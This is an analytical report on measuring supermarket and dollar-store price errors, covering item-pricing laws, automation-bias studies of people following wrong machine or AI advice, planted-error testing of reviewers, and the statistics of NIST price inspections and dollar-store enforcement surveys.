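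Numbers this small are also poor at telling good stores from bad ones. If every store were equally inaccurate and complaints arrived at random, the chance that a given store received none would be

*e*<sup>−1.4</sup> ≈ 0.25.

About a quarter of the stores would therefore have no complaints on record after more than three years. A store that drew complaints at twice the average rate would still have a 23% chance of logging one or none. By contrast, if a store overcharges on 9% of its products, a check of 50 random items has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one overcharge.

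A manager shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that prices are accurate. Complaints are more useful for finding specific errors, because each one includes a product and a date, which is enough for an employee to check the label, the neighbouring labels and any promotion that started or ended that week.

### Whether a price on every item is worth its cost

A price on each package would spare shoppers most of these difficulties. Nine US states still had laws requiring item pricing in 2008, when Bergen and four colleagues published *When Little Things Mean a Lot*. They recorded 3,240 prices by hand in 20 supermarkets in neighbouring suburbs across three states. New York required item pricing, New Jersey did not, and Connecticut exempted stores with electronic shelf labels. Prices in stores that had to mark items were on average 20 to 25 cents higher than in the New Jersey stores,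 or roughly 8% to 10%. Prices in stores with electronic labels were about 10 cents higher than in New Jersey.

The proposed explanation is that stickers make a store more expensive to run. Marking takes an extra 2.2 to 5.5 seconds per item, and every package needs a new sticker when its price changes. One chain legally required to use stickers spent $1.33 on each price change and changed 1,578 prices a week, compared with an average of 52 cents and 3,916 changes at four other chains. Fewer price changes also mean fewer chances for a label to become outdated, a benefit the study did not count.

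If stickers prevented every overcharge, as the study assumed, they would save shoppers 0.9 cents per item at the error rates in the FTC's 1998 report, or 6.9 cents based on a 1993 *Money* magazine survey. The study's ten-to-one ratio of costs to benefits fits the lower figure. With the higher figure, the ratio is only about three to one.

The cost estimate is also less reliable than it looks. At the four chains with stores in both New York and New Jersey, the price gap in the larger sample of stores was about 19 cents at two chains, 7 cents at the third and 1 cent at the fourth. Some of the overall difference may therefore come from which chains operate where, and the team conceded that New York might be a more expensive place to do business. The estimate of $154,000 a year for marking items comes from a study for New York's food merchants, who had no motive to understate the expense. That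 sum is about 1% of an average supermarket's revenue, or 2.5 cents on a $2.50 item, so it is hard to see why marking items would raise prices by 8%.

If the true cost of stickers is nearer 1% of sales, whether they are worthwhile depends on how accurate the store's prices are. In an ordinary supermarket with the FTC's error rates, stickers would still cost more than twice what they could save. In Wisconsin, overcharges affected 9% of products and averaged 17% above the stated price, which comes to about 1.5% of a typical bill. Stickers there might save as much as they cost if shoppers used them to catch most of the errors. But a sticker takes as long to put on a $1 item as on a $5 one, so marking would cost a discount store more than 1% of its sales.

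It is uncertain how much shoppers would use price stickers on items. In Dickson and Sawyer's study, shoppers at the only store with item pricing estimated prices significantly more accurately than shoppers elsewhere, though apparently not because they used price information better at the shelf. Bergen's team cited the study as evidence that item pricing does not necessarily improve recall. One store is not enough to settle the question, and recall is the wrong measure because shoppers don't have to remember a price that is on the item.

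Some places have required stickers only where a store's pricing record justified them. Massachusetts offered an exemption to stores with 98% accuracy. In Philadelphia, a store whose overcharges exceeded its undercharges had to mark every item until it passed four inspections in a row. Such rules spare accurate stores the expense and give the others a reason to improve. They are less promising for thinly staffed stores, because employees who can't keep one label per product up to date probably won't manage a sticker on every package.

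## Testing whether staff can notice and correct an error

Dollar General says it expects employees to correct wrong prices for customers. An employee can do that only if she notices that a price is wrong, knows the right one, has the authority to override the register and has time to act. Suppose each condition holds 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones held. Staff would correct 0.7<sup>4</sup> of the errors, or about 24%. A manager who looked at only one condition might still think the process was working fairly well.

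A store that tests the conditions separately can see which one to fix. Telling cashiers to be more alert achieves nothing if they can't check the shelf price, and even those who can check it can't correct an error if only an absent manager can approve the correction.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Much of the early evidence on whether people notice automation errors comes from flight simulators. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the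 constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A cashier who bags, takes payment and watches a register that behaves the same way all day is closer to the participants who handled several tasks with a constant routine.

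Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave half of 80 students an automated aid in a basic flight simulator and gave the other half only the instruments. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. A report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, gives the numbers for what appears to be the same experiment. The aid failed to prompt the students in six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

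These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. But they outscored the students without an aid, by about 89 correct responses to 84, because the aid was usually right. The warning in Aviation Today is fair for the events the aid got wrong, but it is misleading about the session as a whole.

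The students could have checked a gauge on the same screen, but a cashier usually can't see the shelf price. Automation bias requires available information that contradicts the system, so a cashier who accepts a register price of $6.19 for a carton of eggs marked $3.99 usually isn't showing it. The term fits better when a customer shows a manager a photograph of the shelf tag and the manager still believes the register.

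Experiments with AI have found effects of very different sizes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, most received advice they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

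Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) replaced a correct judgement with an AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and a wrong judgement with a right one in 29. These percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice. Participants in both experiments also formed their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a cashier sees the register's price first and often has no view of her own.

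*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports much larger effects. In one experiment it covers, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens at work, where systems are wrong far less often and patients' treatment depends on the answers.

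Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Its conditions are closer to those at a checkout, where the register never marks a price as doubtful. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had chosen a set of scans with unusually many errors.

People may take more care when the task is their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The radiologists, however, were experts doing a familiar task. Training does not guarantee that people will avoid the bias either.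 In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, and they still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Because the laboratory results differ so much, a store can't assume that any of their percentages applies to its own cashiers and has to test them. To test whether cashiers notice errors, rather than whether they know the correct prices, a manager can use a price that anyone would recognise as wrong. She puts a special barcode on one loaf of bread so that it rings up at $40, and sends somebody the cashier doesn't know to buy it with nine other items at a busy time. If the cashier says nothing, better information about prices would not have helped. The barcode should exist only on that loaf, so that no real customer pays the false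 price. The test gives an upper limit on how often cashiers notice errors, since $6.19 for eggs looks far more ordinary than $40 for bread.

### Knowing the right price

Bainbridge expected people to lose their skill once a machine did the work. Recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence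 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

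Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also worried about differences between the two groups of patients. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen, although the later patients were also slightly younger. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. In reply to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

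A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

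The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* found a "reassuring signal" in a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that long anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen's team suggests that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. Doctors who use the tool on some days may search less carefully on days without it, then recover the habit after a few months without the tool.

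Little of this carries over directly to cashiers. A doctor searching for polyps uses a skill that remains valid from one patient to the next, but knowledge of prices goes out of date. If a store changes 400 prices a week, no cashier could keep them all in memory, however much she practiced. The habit of looking for errors may carry over, though. In that respect, a cashier is in the same position as the Polish doctors, except that she never works a day without the automated system.

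In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that it is reasonable for people to shift their attention elsewhere when a tool does part of their job, as long as the institution preserves the abilities it needs when the tool fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI turned off. Drilling cashiers on prices would waste time, so the equivalent for a shop is to give them a reliable way to find the displayed price.

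A manager can test whether a cashier knows the prices by showing her 20 products with a price beside each, ten of them about 50 cents above the shelf label. The cashier marks the prices she thinks are wrong, first from memory and then with whatever she can normally consult at the till. If she guessed, she would classify about ten correctly. If she gets 11 from memory and 19 with a copy of the week's offers, the copy is worth keeping at every till. If her only aid is the register's price-check button, she will repeat the price file's mistakes. British sub-postmasters faced a worse version of this problem when they disputed Horizon's figures without access to the data behind them.

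People don't always use the right answer when they have it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, with half of the doctors given access to the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez tentatively suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one, so the doctors couldn't tell when to accept it. Checking a price only requires comparing two numbers, so cashiers should benefit more from a good reference than those doctors did.

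### Authority to override the register

Retailers say their staff can correct mistakes, as Kroger does in its "Make It Right" policy. But according to the FTC, Family Dollar's customers repeatedly complained that staff refused to honour displayed prices. The manager who reportedly took down the diaper tag in Michigan presumably had the authority to correct the charge, but either believed the register or preferred to believe it.

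Dollar General's own log of more than 29,000 complaints about marked prices is hard to reconcile with its stated policy of correcting such errors on request, even if some of those customers never asked at the till. Complaints about Family Dollar don't disprove what Dollar General says about itself.

Retailers also have a good reason to restrict overrides, since cashiers could use them to give discounts to friends. Limiting the size of an override removes most of that risk. The average overcharge in the FTC's test purchases at Dollar General was about 45 cents, so letting cashiers correct differences of up to $5 without approval, with each correction logged, would cover nearly all of those overcharges.

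Staff who are formally allowed to correct a price may still not do so if it feels risky. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, observed when discussing doctors that an expert who overrules a computer may later have to defend the decision, and that agreeing with it can seem safer. A cashier has the same reason to accept the system's price if her supervisor asks her to explain every override but never asks about an overcharge she let through.

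To test whether staff have the authority to correct a price, a manager from another branch can send someone to buy a product whose shelf price is lower than its register price, show the cashier a photograph of the label and ask for the lower price. Repeating this on different shifts shows whether the cashier can make the correction herself, whether anyone with the code is in the building, and whether the answer depends on who is working. If staff grant all ten requests in a test, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, so the test needs repeating. Even a single refusal is useful immediately because the manager can ask the employee what stopped her.

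### Time to do it

Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people follow a machine more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave up correct judgements at about the same 7% rate whether or not they were hurried, though their estimates were less accurate when they were. But they had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a cashier who wants to settle a dispute may have to leave the till to find the label. An employee working alone, like the former assistant manager in Illinois, would have to leave the register unattended to check it.

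Attendants at self-checkouts have the same problem several times over. Suppose one attendant covers six machines, each serving a customer with ten items every three minutes. The machines process 1,200 items an hour, or one every three seconds, so nobody could check the prices as they appear. Suppose also that one customer in five needs help with something, such as proof of age or a barcode that won't scan. The attendant then gets 24 calls an hour. If a price dispute takes her four minutes because she has to walk to the shelf, and calls arrive at random, the chance that at least one more customer needs her before she gets back is

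1 − *e*<sup>−24 × 4/60</sup> ≈ 0.80.

Halving the number of machines lowers this only to 55%. Keeping all six machines and cutting the check to 30 seconds, for instance by accepting a photograph of the label, lowers it to 18%. These figures are illustrative. A store can get its own by counting calls for an hour and timing a few disputes at busy and quiet times. If staff usually walk to the shelf on a quiet morning but refuse or guess on a Saturday afternoon, they lack time rather than authority.

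Correcting an error also takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, with deliberate mistakes, and labelled them as AI output. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so more errors got through, but their overall accuracy was no worse. An override screen that requires a reason, a new price and a manager's code would probably discourage cashiers in the same way. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though a larger one might have.

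### Planting errors to find the catch rate

Some employees check price changes before they go live by comparing the new entries in the price file with the prices head office approved. A manager can't measure how well these reviewers work by counting the errors they miss, because nobody knows about those errors. The manager can instead plant known errors among the new entries and count how many the reviewers catch.

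Suppose a week's list contains 400 price changes. The manager makes 20 of them wrong, keeps a record of which ones and gives the list to the reviewer as usual. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%. She also finds nine real errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors on the list was about

9 ÷ 0.60 = 15,

and she missed about six. The manager should run the test on a copy, or remove every planted error before the prices reach the registers, since the reviewer will have missed eight of those as well.

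The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to spot, which is often false. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that were wrong only under the rules for what to count. Similar errors in a price list would be, in the same order, $9.63 typed as $6.93, a price meant for the next size up, and a discount applied to a product the offer excludes. If the manager plants only typing mistakes and the reviewer catches 82% of them, finding nine real errors suggests a total of 11. But if the real errors all involve the terms of offers and she catches only 31% of those, the true total is about 29. A manager should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes the store has actually made, in roughly the same mix, and work out a separate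 catch rate for each kind once there are enough of them.

Twenty planted errors are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If staff catch 12, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about 11 and 25. Repeating the test for five weeks would give 100 planted errors and narrow that range considerably. The manager should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected all 400 prices would catch every planted error.

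A reviewer who knows that the store plants errors may look harder, so the test could overstate how well she normally does. The evidence on this is mixed. In the simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. In Beck's experiment, people who had just seen three wrong figures in a row caught later mistakes no better than people who had seen three right ones, but participants checked only ten tables, which may be too few for anyone to become complacent. A store can mostly avoid this problem by planting a few errors at random every week. The tested weeks are then the ordinary weeks, and any extra care the reviewer takes benefits customers.

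## Measuring the error rate in a store

A catch rate shows how well a reviewer catches errors, but not how many prices in the store are wrong. To measure that, someone has to compare the displayed price with the price the register charges for a sample of products. Government inspectors call this a price verification inspection, and the 2026 edition of NIST's Handbook 130 describes it in enough detail for a store manager to copy.

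### Choosing and scanning the sample

The inspector first divides the sales floor into areas, such as a department, one side of an aisle or a group of displays, and spreads the sample across them. In a NIST example, a food store has 30 areas and the sample is 100 items, so the inspector takes three items from each area and one more from ten of them.

For a random sample, the inspector starts at any shelf, counts along five, ten or 15 products and checks the one she reaches. Then she moves down a shelf and counts again. On her next visit she starts somewhere else. She isn't supposed to hunt for labels that look wrong. If she notices one, she has the store correct it but leaves it out of the sample, because including it would overstate the store's error rate. The sample should also include at least five to ten items that the store weighs or codes itself, such as loose fruit.

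A stratified sample concentrates on the kinds of product where errors seem likely. A typical one has 25 regularly priced items and 25 from groups such as advertised specials, end-of-aisle displays, and the bread and soft drinks that suppliers' drivers deliver and usually price. It suits a store that has already failed a random inspection or drawn complaints about one type of product. If the inspector samples only advertised specials, the result applies only to those items.

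An inspector can use a hand-held scanner, but it has to read the price file that the registers are using. A scanner loaded with yesterday's copy could miss a price that failed to reach the registers overnight. Ohio's county auditors use one synced to the store's register system, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Motion for TRO Dollar General*, a request for a temporary restraining order against the chain. When the scanner shows a mismatch, under NIST's procedure the inspector scans the item again at a register and prints a receipt as evidence of what a customer would have paid.

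Some mismatches don't count as errors. If the price file has no entry for an item, the inspector checks a neighbouring product instead. The missing entry counts as an error only if the cashier, using the store's normal method for such items, arrives at the wrong price. An undercharge doesn't count if the store can show during the visit that it was intentional. Stores that time their price changes carefully create these undercharges because they lower a price in the file before the label, and raise it on the label before the file.

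The inspector also disregards an error if the label has obviously fallen off or an unauthorised person has moved it. This is fair to the store, but a shopper looking at an empty label holder still has no price to compare with the one charged. A manager doing her own check should count missing labels separately.

### The pass rule and what it detects

In a store with three or fewer registers, the inspector checks 50 items, and the store fails if more than one price is wrong. In a larger store she checks 100 items, and the store fails if more than two are wrong. To save time, she can split either sample in half. In a larger store, for example, she checks 50 items first. The store passes if she finds no more than one error and fails if she finds three or more. If she finds exactly two, she checks another 50, and the store passes only if all of those prices are right.

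Undercharges count towards failing an inspection, but NIST recommends fines and other penalties only for overcharges. Warren County's *NCWM National Pricing Survey*, a spreadsheet of inspections in a New York county, includes a dollar store that had four overcharges and two undercharges among 100 items. Its total error rate was 6% and its overcharge rate was 4%, so it failed on both measures. With two overcharges and four undercharges, it would still have failed, but NIST would not have recommended a fine.

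Luck affects the result, because the inspector sees only a small part of the stock. Let *p* be the share of all prices in the store that are wrong, and suppose errors are scattered independently. With a single sample of 100 items, the chance of finding no more than two errors is

(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> + 100*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>99</sup> + 4,950*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>98</sup>.

The three terms are the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors. If *p* is 2%, they are 0.133, 0.271 and 0.273, so the store passes about 68% of the time. Under the two-stage plan, it passes with no errors or one error in the first 50 items, or with two in the first 50 and none in the second:

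0.364 + 0.372 + 0.186 × 0.364 ≈ 0.80.

The same calculation gives the chance of passing at other error rates:

| True error rate | Small store, 50 items at once | Larger store, 100 items at once | Larger store, 50 items and then 50 more if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| 2% | 74% | 68% | 80% |
| 5% | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.2% | 3% |

The two-stage plan is more lenient because a store with one error in the first 50 items passes without the inspector checking the second 50, which might contain two more errors. Under that plan, a store where one price in 20 is wrong passes almost a third of the time.

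A store that meets the standard can also fail the 100-item check. If exactly 2% of its prices are wrong, it fails about one time in three, so a single failure may be bad luck. To have a 95% chance of passing, the store would need a true error rate of about 0.8%.

Companies sometimes use much weaker rules for their own checks. An order announced by the Ohio Attorney General requires Dollar General's district managers to check at least 25 items in each Ohio store every 45 days and notify head office if more than five are wrong. If 10% of a store's prices are wrong, a 25-item check has only about a 3% chance of triggering a report, and even at 20% the chance is only 38%. A store that would almost certainly fail a government inspection could therefore go unreported to head office for a long time.

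### Why a pass is a poor estimate

NIST warns that routine samples "should not be used to estimate the overall accuracy of prices in a store". One reason is that these samples are small. If an inspector finds two errors in 100 items, the store's true error rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. If the inspector finds no errors in 50 items, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%.

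The procedure can also bias the estimate. If the first 50 items include two errors and both are on advertised specials, the inspector should include more specials in the next 50. That helps her find a problem, but the sample's error rate will probably be higher than the store's. Errors also tend to cluster. If an employee missed one aisle on label day, the measured error rate can depend heavily on how many products the sample includes from that aisle. The pass probabilities in the table assume no clustering, so real results will vary more.

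A manager who wants to estimate the error rate needs a larger sample and shouldn't stop early. To measure a rate of around 2% to within one percentage point, she would need to check about 750 products, drawn at random from the full list of what the store stocks. At 15 seconds per product, this would take about three hours.

She also has to decide whether to measure wrong labels or wrong charges. If a store stocks 8,000 products and the only wrong price is on its best-selling milk, its product error rate is about 0.01%, yet hundreds of customers a day might pay the wrong amount. To estimate the share of purchases affected, she could pick entries at random from the previous day's sales records and check the prices of those products.

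### A 50-item check followed by a 300-item one

North Carolina deals with small samples by treating the first one as a screening test. According to WHQR's *NC joins lawsuit alleging that Dollar General routinely advertises incorrect prices* (2026), an inspector who finds an error rate above 2% on 50 items discusses it with the retailer, and the state fines the store only if it also fails a follow-up check of 300 items. Only overcharges count against the store, which can have up to one in the first check and six in the second without failing.

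If nothing changes between the two checks, a store that overcharges on 1% of its items has about a 0.3% chance of failing both. The chance rises to about 10% at a 2% overcharge rate and 72% at 5%. A store with a 5% rate has a 28% chance of passing the first check but less than a 1% chance of passing the 300-item check, so most such stores that escape a fine do so at the first check.

NIST's model policy reaches a similar result with more visits. For a store on the normal schedule, it recommends a notice after the first failure, a warning after the second and a penalty after the third. With single samples of 100 items, a store with a 5% overcharge rate and no undercharges would fail three times in a row about 69% of the time, and a store with a 2% rate would do so about 3% of the time. North Carolina reaches a decision after two visits, but one of those visits takes much longer.

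Error rates usually drop between North Carolina's two checks. The N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services described a store that overcharged on six of 50 items in January 2026 and ten of 300 in February, a drop from 12% to 3.33%. The store may have corrected its labels after the first visit, but its true error rate may also have stayed the same, because the first result is consistent with a rate between about 5% and 24% and the second with one between 1.6% and 6%.

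Inspectors recheck only stores that did badly the first time, and some of those were unlucky in which items the inspector picked. Their second results will be better on average even if nobody corrects a label. In the N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *10 stores pay fines following price scanning errors* (2026), all four stores that failed a 50-item check and then a 300-item one had lower error rates the second time, with one falling from 16% to 6.33%. A regulator who attributed the whole improvement to a warning after the first check would overestimate the warning's effect.

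Repeated large samples make it unlikely that a store failed by chance. A Family Dollar in Winston-Salem failed ten 300-item checks in a row between January 2023 and September 2024, with overcharge rates between 4.33% and 13.33%, according to the N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services. If its true overcharge rate had been 2% throughout, the chance of ten straight failures would have been less than one in 10,000.

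### What the national surveys found

Officials have used versions of this procedure in three large surveys since the 1990s. In the first, which the FTC published in 1996, inspectors visited 294 stores in seven states, and 45% of the stores passed. In the much larger 1998 survey, 71% of inspections passed, and 3.35% of items had a wrong price, down from 4.82% in the first survey.

Prices may well have become more accurate between 1996 and 1998, because the first report drew a lot of publicity. But the inspectors also changed their method. In 1996 they used stratified samples from several merchandise groups, while in 1998 they checked sale and regular items separately where they could. Different states took part, and each chose its own stores, so the FTC cautioned that the 1998 results could not be projected to the whole country.

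NCWM, the association of weights and measures officials that organised the most recent survey, says it followed reports of serious pricing problems from many jurisdictions in 2022 and 2023. The *2024 NCWM National Price Verification Survey Report* (Brooks, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,462 inspections in 26 states during January and February 2024. The inspectors checked 419,237 items, and 23% of locations failed. If only overcharges had counted, 12% would have failed.

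The organisers asked each state to inspect at least five stores of each type and to include a variety of chains, regardless of their records. They excluded follow-up visits to stores that had failed. The survey therefore reflects ordinary stores better than most enforcement figures do, though officials still chose which stores to inspect.

| Store type | Inspections | Failed | Items with a wrong price |
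|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 800 | 34% | 4.9% |
| Dollar or discount | 1,169 | 29% | 3.5% |
| Automotive | 582 | 27% | 3.1% |
| Big box or department | 693 | 26% | 2.1% |
| Home centre | 500 | 24% | 2.1% |
| Supercentre | 353 | 24% | 1.8% |
| Drug store or pharmacy | 671 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Grocery or supermarket | 1,381 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Other | 698 | 15% | 1.7% |
| Clothing | 463 | 12% | 1.1% |
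| Warehouse club | 152 | 12% | 0.9% |

Convenience stores did worse than the dollar stores that get most of the publicity. Small differences in failure rates mean little, because inspectors took larger samples in some types of store. Supercentres failed more often than drug stores even though slightly fewer of their prices were wrong.

The 23% figure is the share of stores that failed inspection, not the share with more than 2% of their prices wrong. Across all types, about 2.3% of items had a wrong price. If every store in the country had exactly that error rate, about 26% would fail a two-stage inspection by chance. The failure rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether errors are concentrated in a minority of stores or occur at a low rate everywhere.

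The share of inspections that found no errors is more informative than the average error rate. If every store had the same 2.3% error rate, roughly 27% of inspections of average size would find no errors, but 57% of those in the survey found none. Errors must be concentrated in some stores, and the stores that failed inspection had an average error rate of 9%. Inspectors can probably achieve more by finding those stores than by visiting every store equally often.

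### Counts of failed inspections

The best-known figures on dollar stores come from a 2025 *Guardian* investigation. As ConsumerAffairs reported, the newspaper found that since January 2022 Dollar General had failed more than 4,300 government inspections in 23 states, and Family Dollar more than 2,100 in 20 states. Members of Congress cited a combined total of 6,400 in their *Letter to Dollar General and Family Dollar re Price Transparency* (2025).

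That total leaves out the inspections that stores passed, so it is not a failure rate. One bad store can also add many failures to it. A Family Dollar in Provo, Utah, failed 28 inspections in a row. Counts of overcharges similarly leave out the items that were priced correctly. The New Jersey Attorney General's *New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs Reaches Settlement with Dollar General* reports more than 2,000 overcharges in 58 stores, or about 34 per store. This means that about a third of the prices checked were too high if inspectors checked 100 items in each store, but only about 3% if they checked 1,000.

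Victoria lists failure rates that the federal complaint against Dollar General gives for some states, including 53% of 73 inspections in New Mexico in early 2026, 24% of 242 in Kentucky in 2023, and at least 20% of 392 in Arkansas. In Tennessee, the company's home state, the rate was just over 10%. The Pennsylvania attorney general put the failure rate at more than 40% between 2019 and 2023, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Dollar General $8.5M settlement* (2026). Some of these rates are much higher than the 29% of dollar and discount stores that failed in the 2024 survey, and others are lower.

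How inspectors choose stores could explain a good deal of the variation. Suppose a state has 90 ordinary stores that each fail 20% of their inspections and ten bad ones that each fail 90%. If inspectors visit every store once a year, 27% of the inspections will be failures. If they visit the ordinary stores once a year and the bad ones six times, as NIST's advice on repeat offenders implies, the failure rate rises to 48%, even though no store has become worse. States preparing a lawsuit may focus even more heavily on bad stores. The Missouri Attorney General's *Petition for Injunction, Restitution, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) cites checks of more than 5,000 items at Dollar General. Those checks are good evidence about the stores investigators visited, but not about Missouri stores in general.

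Repeat inspections of stores that failed also make trends harder to interpret. Spiker, in *Family Dollar To Pay $63M After Shoppers Charged More Than Advertised*, quotes the FTC as saying that the chain's own analysis showed its stores failing 40% of inspections in January 2026, 57% in February and 59% in March. Pricing may have gotten worse quickly over those weeks, but January's failures would also have led to repeat visits in February and March, which would raise the failure rate even if pricing stayed the same.

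Places with no published results are even harder to judge. Dollar General operates in 48 states, and *The Guardian* counted failures in 23. The other 25 may have accurate stores, or they may inspect rarely or not publish their findings. A state can therefore look worse than others because it inspects thoroughly and publishes everything it finds.

### Undercover purchases

An inspection compares prices, while a test purchase shows what a customer would pay. Under NIST's procedure, the inspector picks 10 to 50 items, pays for them like any other shopper, and tells the store only after the sale. Because the cashier doesn't know about the test, the result reflects keying mistakes, discounts that fail at the register, and errors that an alert cashier corrects.

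The FTC made four purchases at Dollar General in early 2026 and found wrong prices on 13 of 58 items in Cleveland, six of 59 in Springfield, Missouri, six of 60 in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania, and five of 59 in Baltimore, according to Victoria. The overall error rate was 12.7%, or 9.6% without Cleveland. An FTC investigator who shopped at a Family Dollar in Pittsburgh that March paid too much for eight of 50 items, as Spiker reports. New York's undercover purchases at Dollar General had an error rate of about 14%.

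The FTC found 30 wrong prices in four baskets of goods from Dollar General. That number is much stronger evidence of a high error rate than the allegation Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz highlight, that every one of the FTC's purchases resulted in overcharges. If a store overcharges on 2% of its items, a basket of 59 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one overcharge, and four such baskets would all contain one about 24% of the time. At that error rate, the FTC would have expected only about five wrong prices in its four baskets.

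The error rates in these purchases are fairly similar, and all are several times the 3.5% for dollar and discount stores in the 2024 survey. But the survey category included chains such as Five Below and Ross, and the agencies were building cases and chose where to shop. The purchases make it very unlikely that those stores met the 2% standard. To estimate a rate for the whole chain, an agency would have to choose the stores at random.

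### Testing whether errors favour the store

If late labels and typing mistakes were equally likely to favor the store or the customer, overcharges and undercharges would roughly balance. NIST advises inspectors who have found at least ten errors that two or three overcharges for every undercharge may indicate systematic problems.

Ten is not many. If each error is equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least *x* overcharges among *n* errors is the sum, for every *k* from *x* to *n*, of

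C(*n*, *k*) ÷ 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Nine or more overcharges out of ten would happen by chance about 1% of the time. But NIST also gives the example of eight overcharges and four undercharges, a ratio of two to one, and a split at least that lopsided towards overcharges would happen 19% of the time in a perfectly even-handed store.

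Brooks and colleagues applied the ratio to samples that were mostly too small for it. Among inspections of at least 100 items, they counted 264 with two to three overcharges per undercharge, and suggested that 124 of these might have systematic errors even though they had passed. An inspection can pass with ten errors only if it covers at least 500 items, and the average inspection covered only 92 even in supercentres, so hardly any of the 124 can have had enough errors for the ratio to be meaningful.

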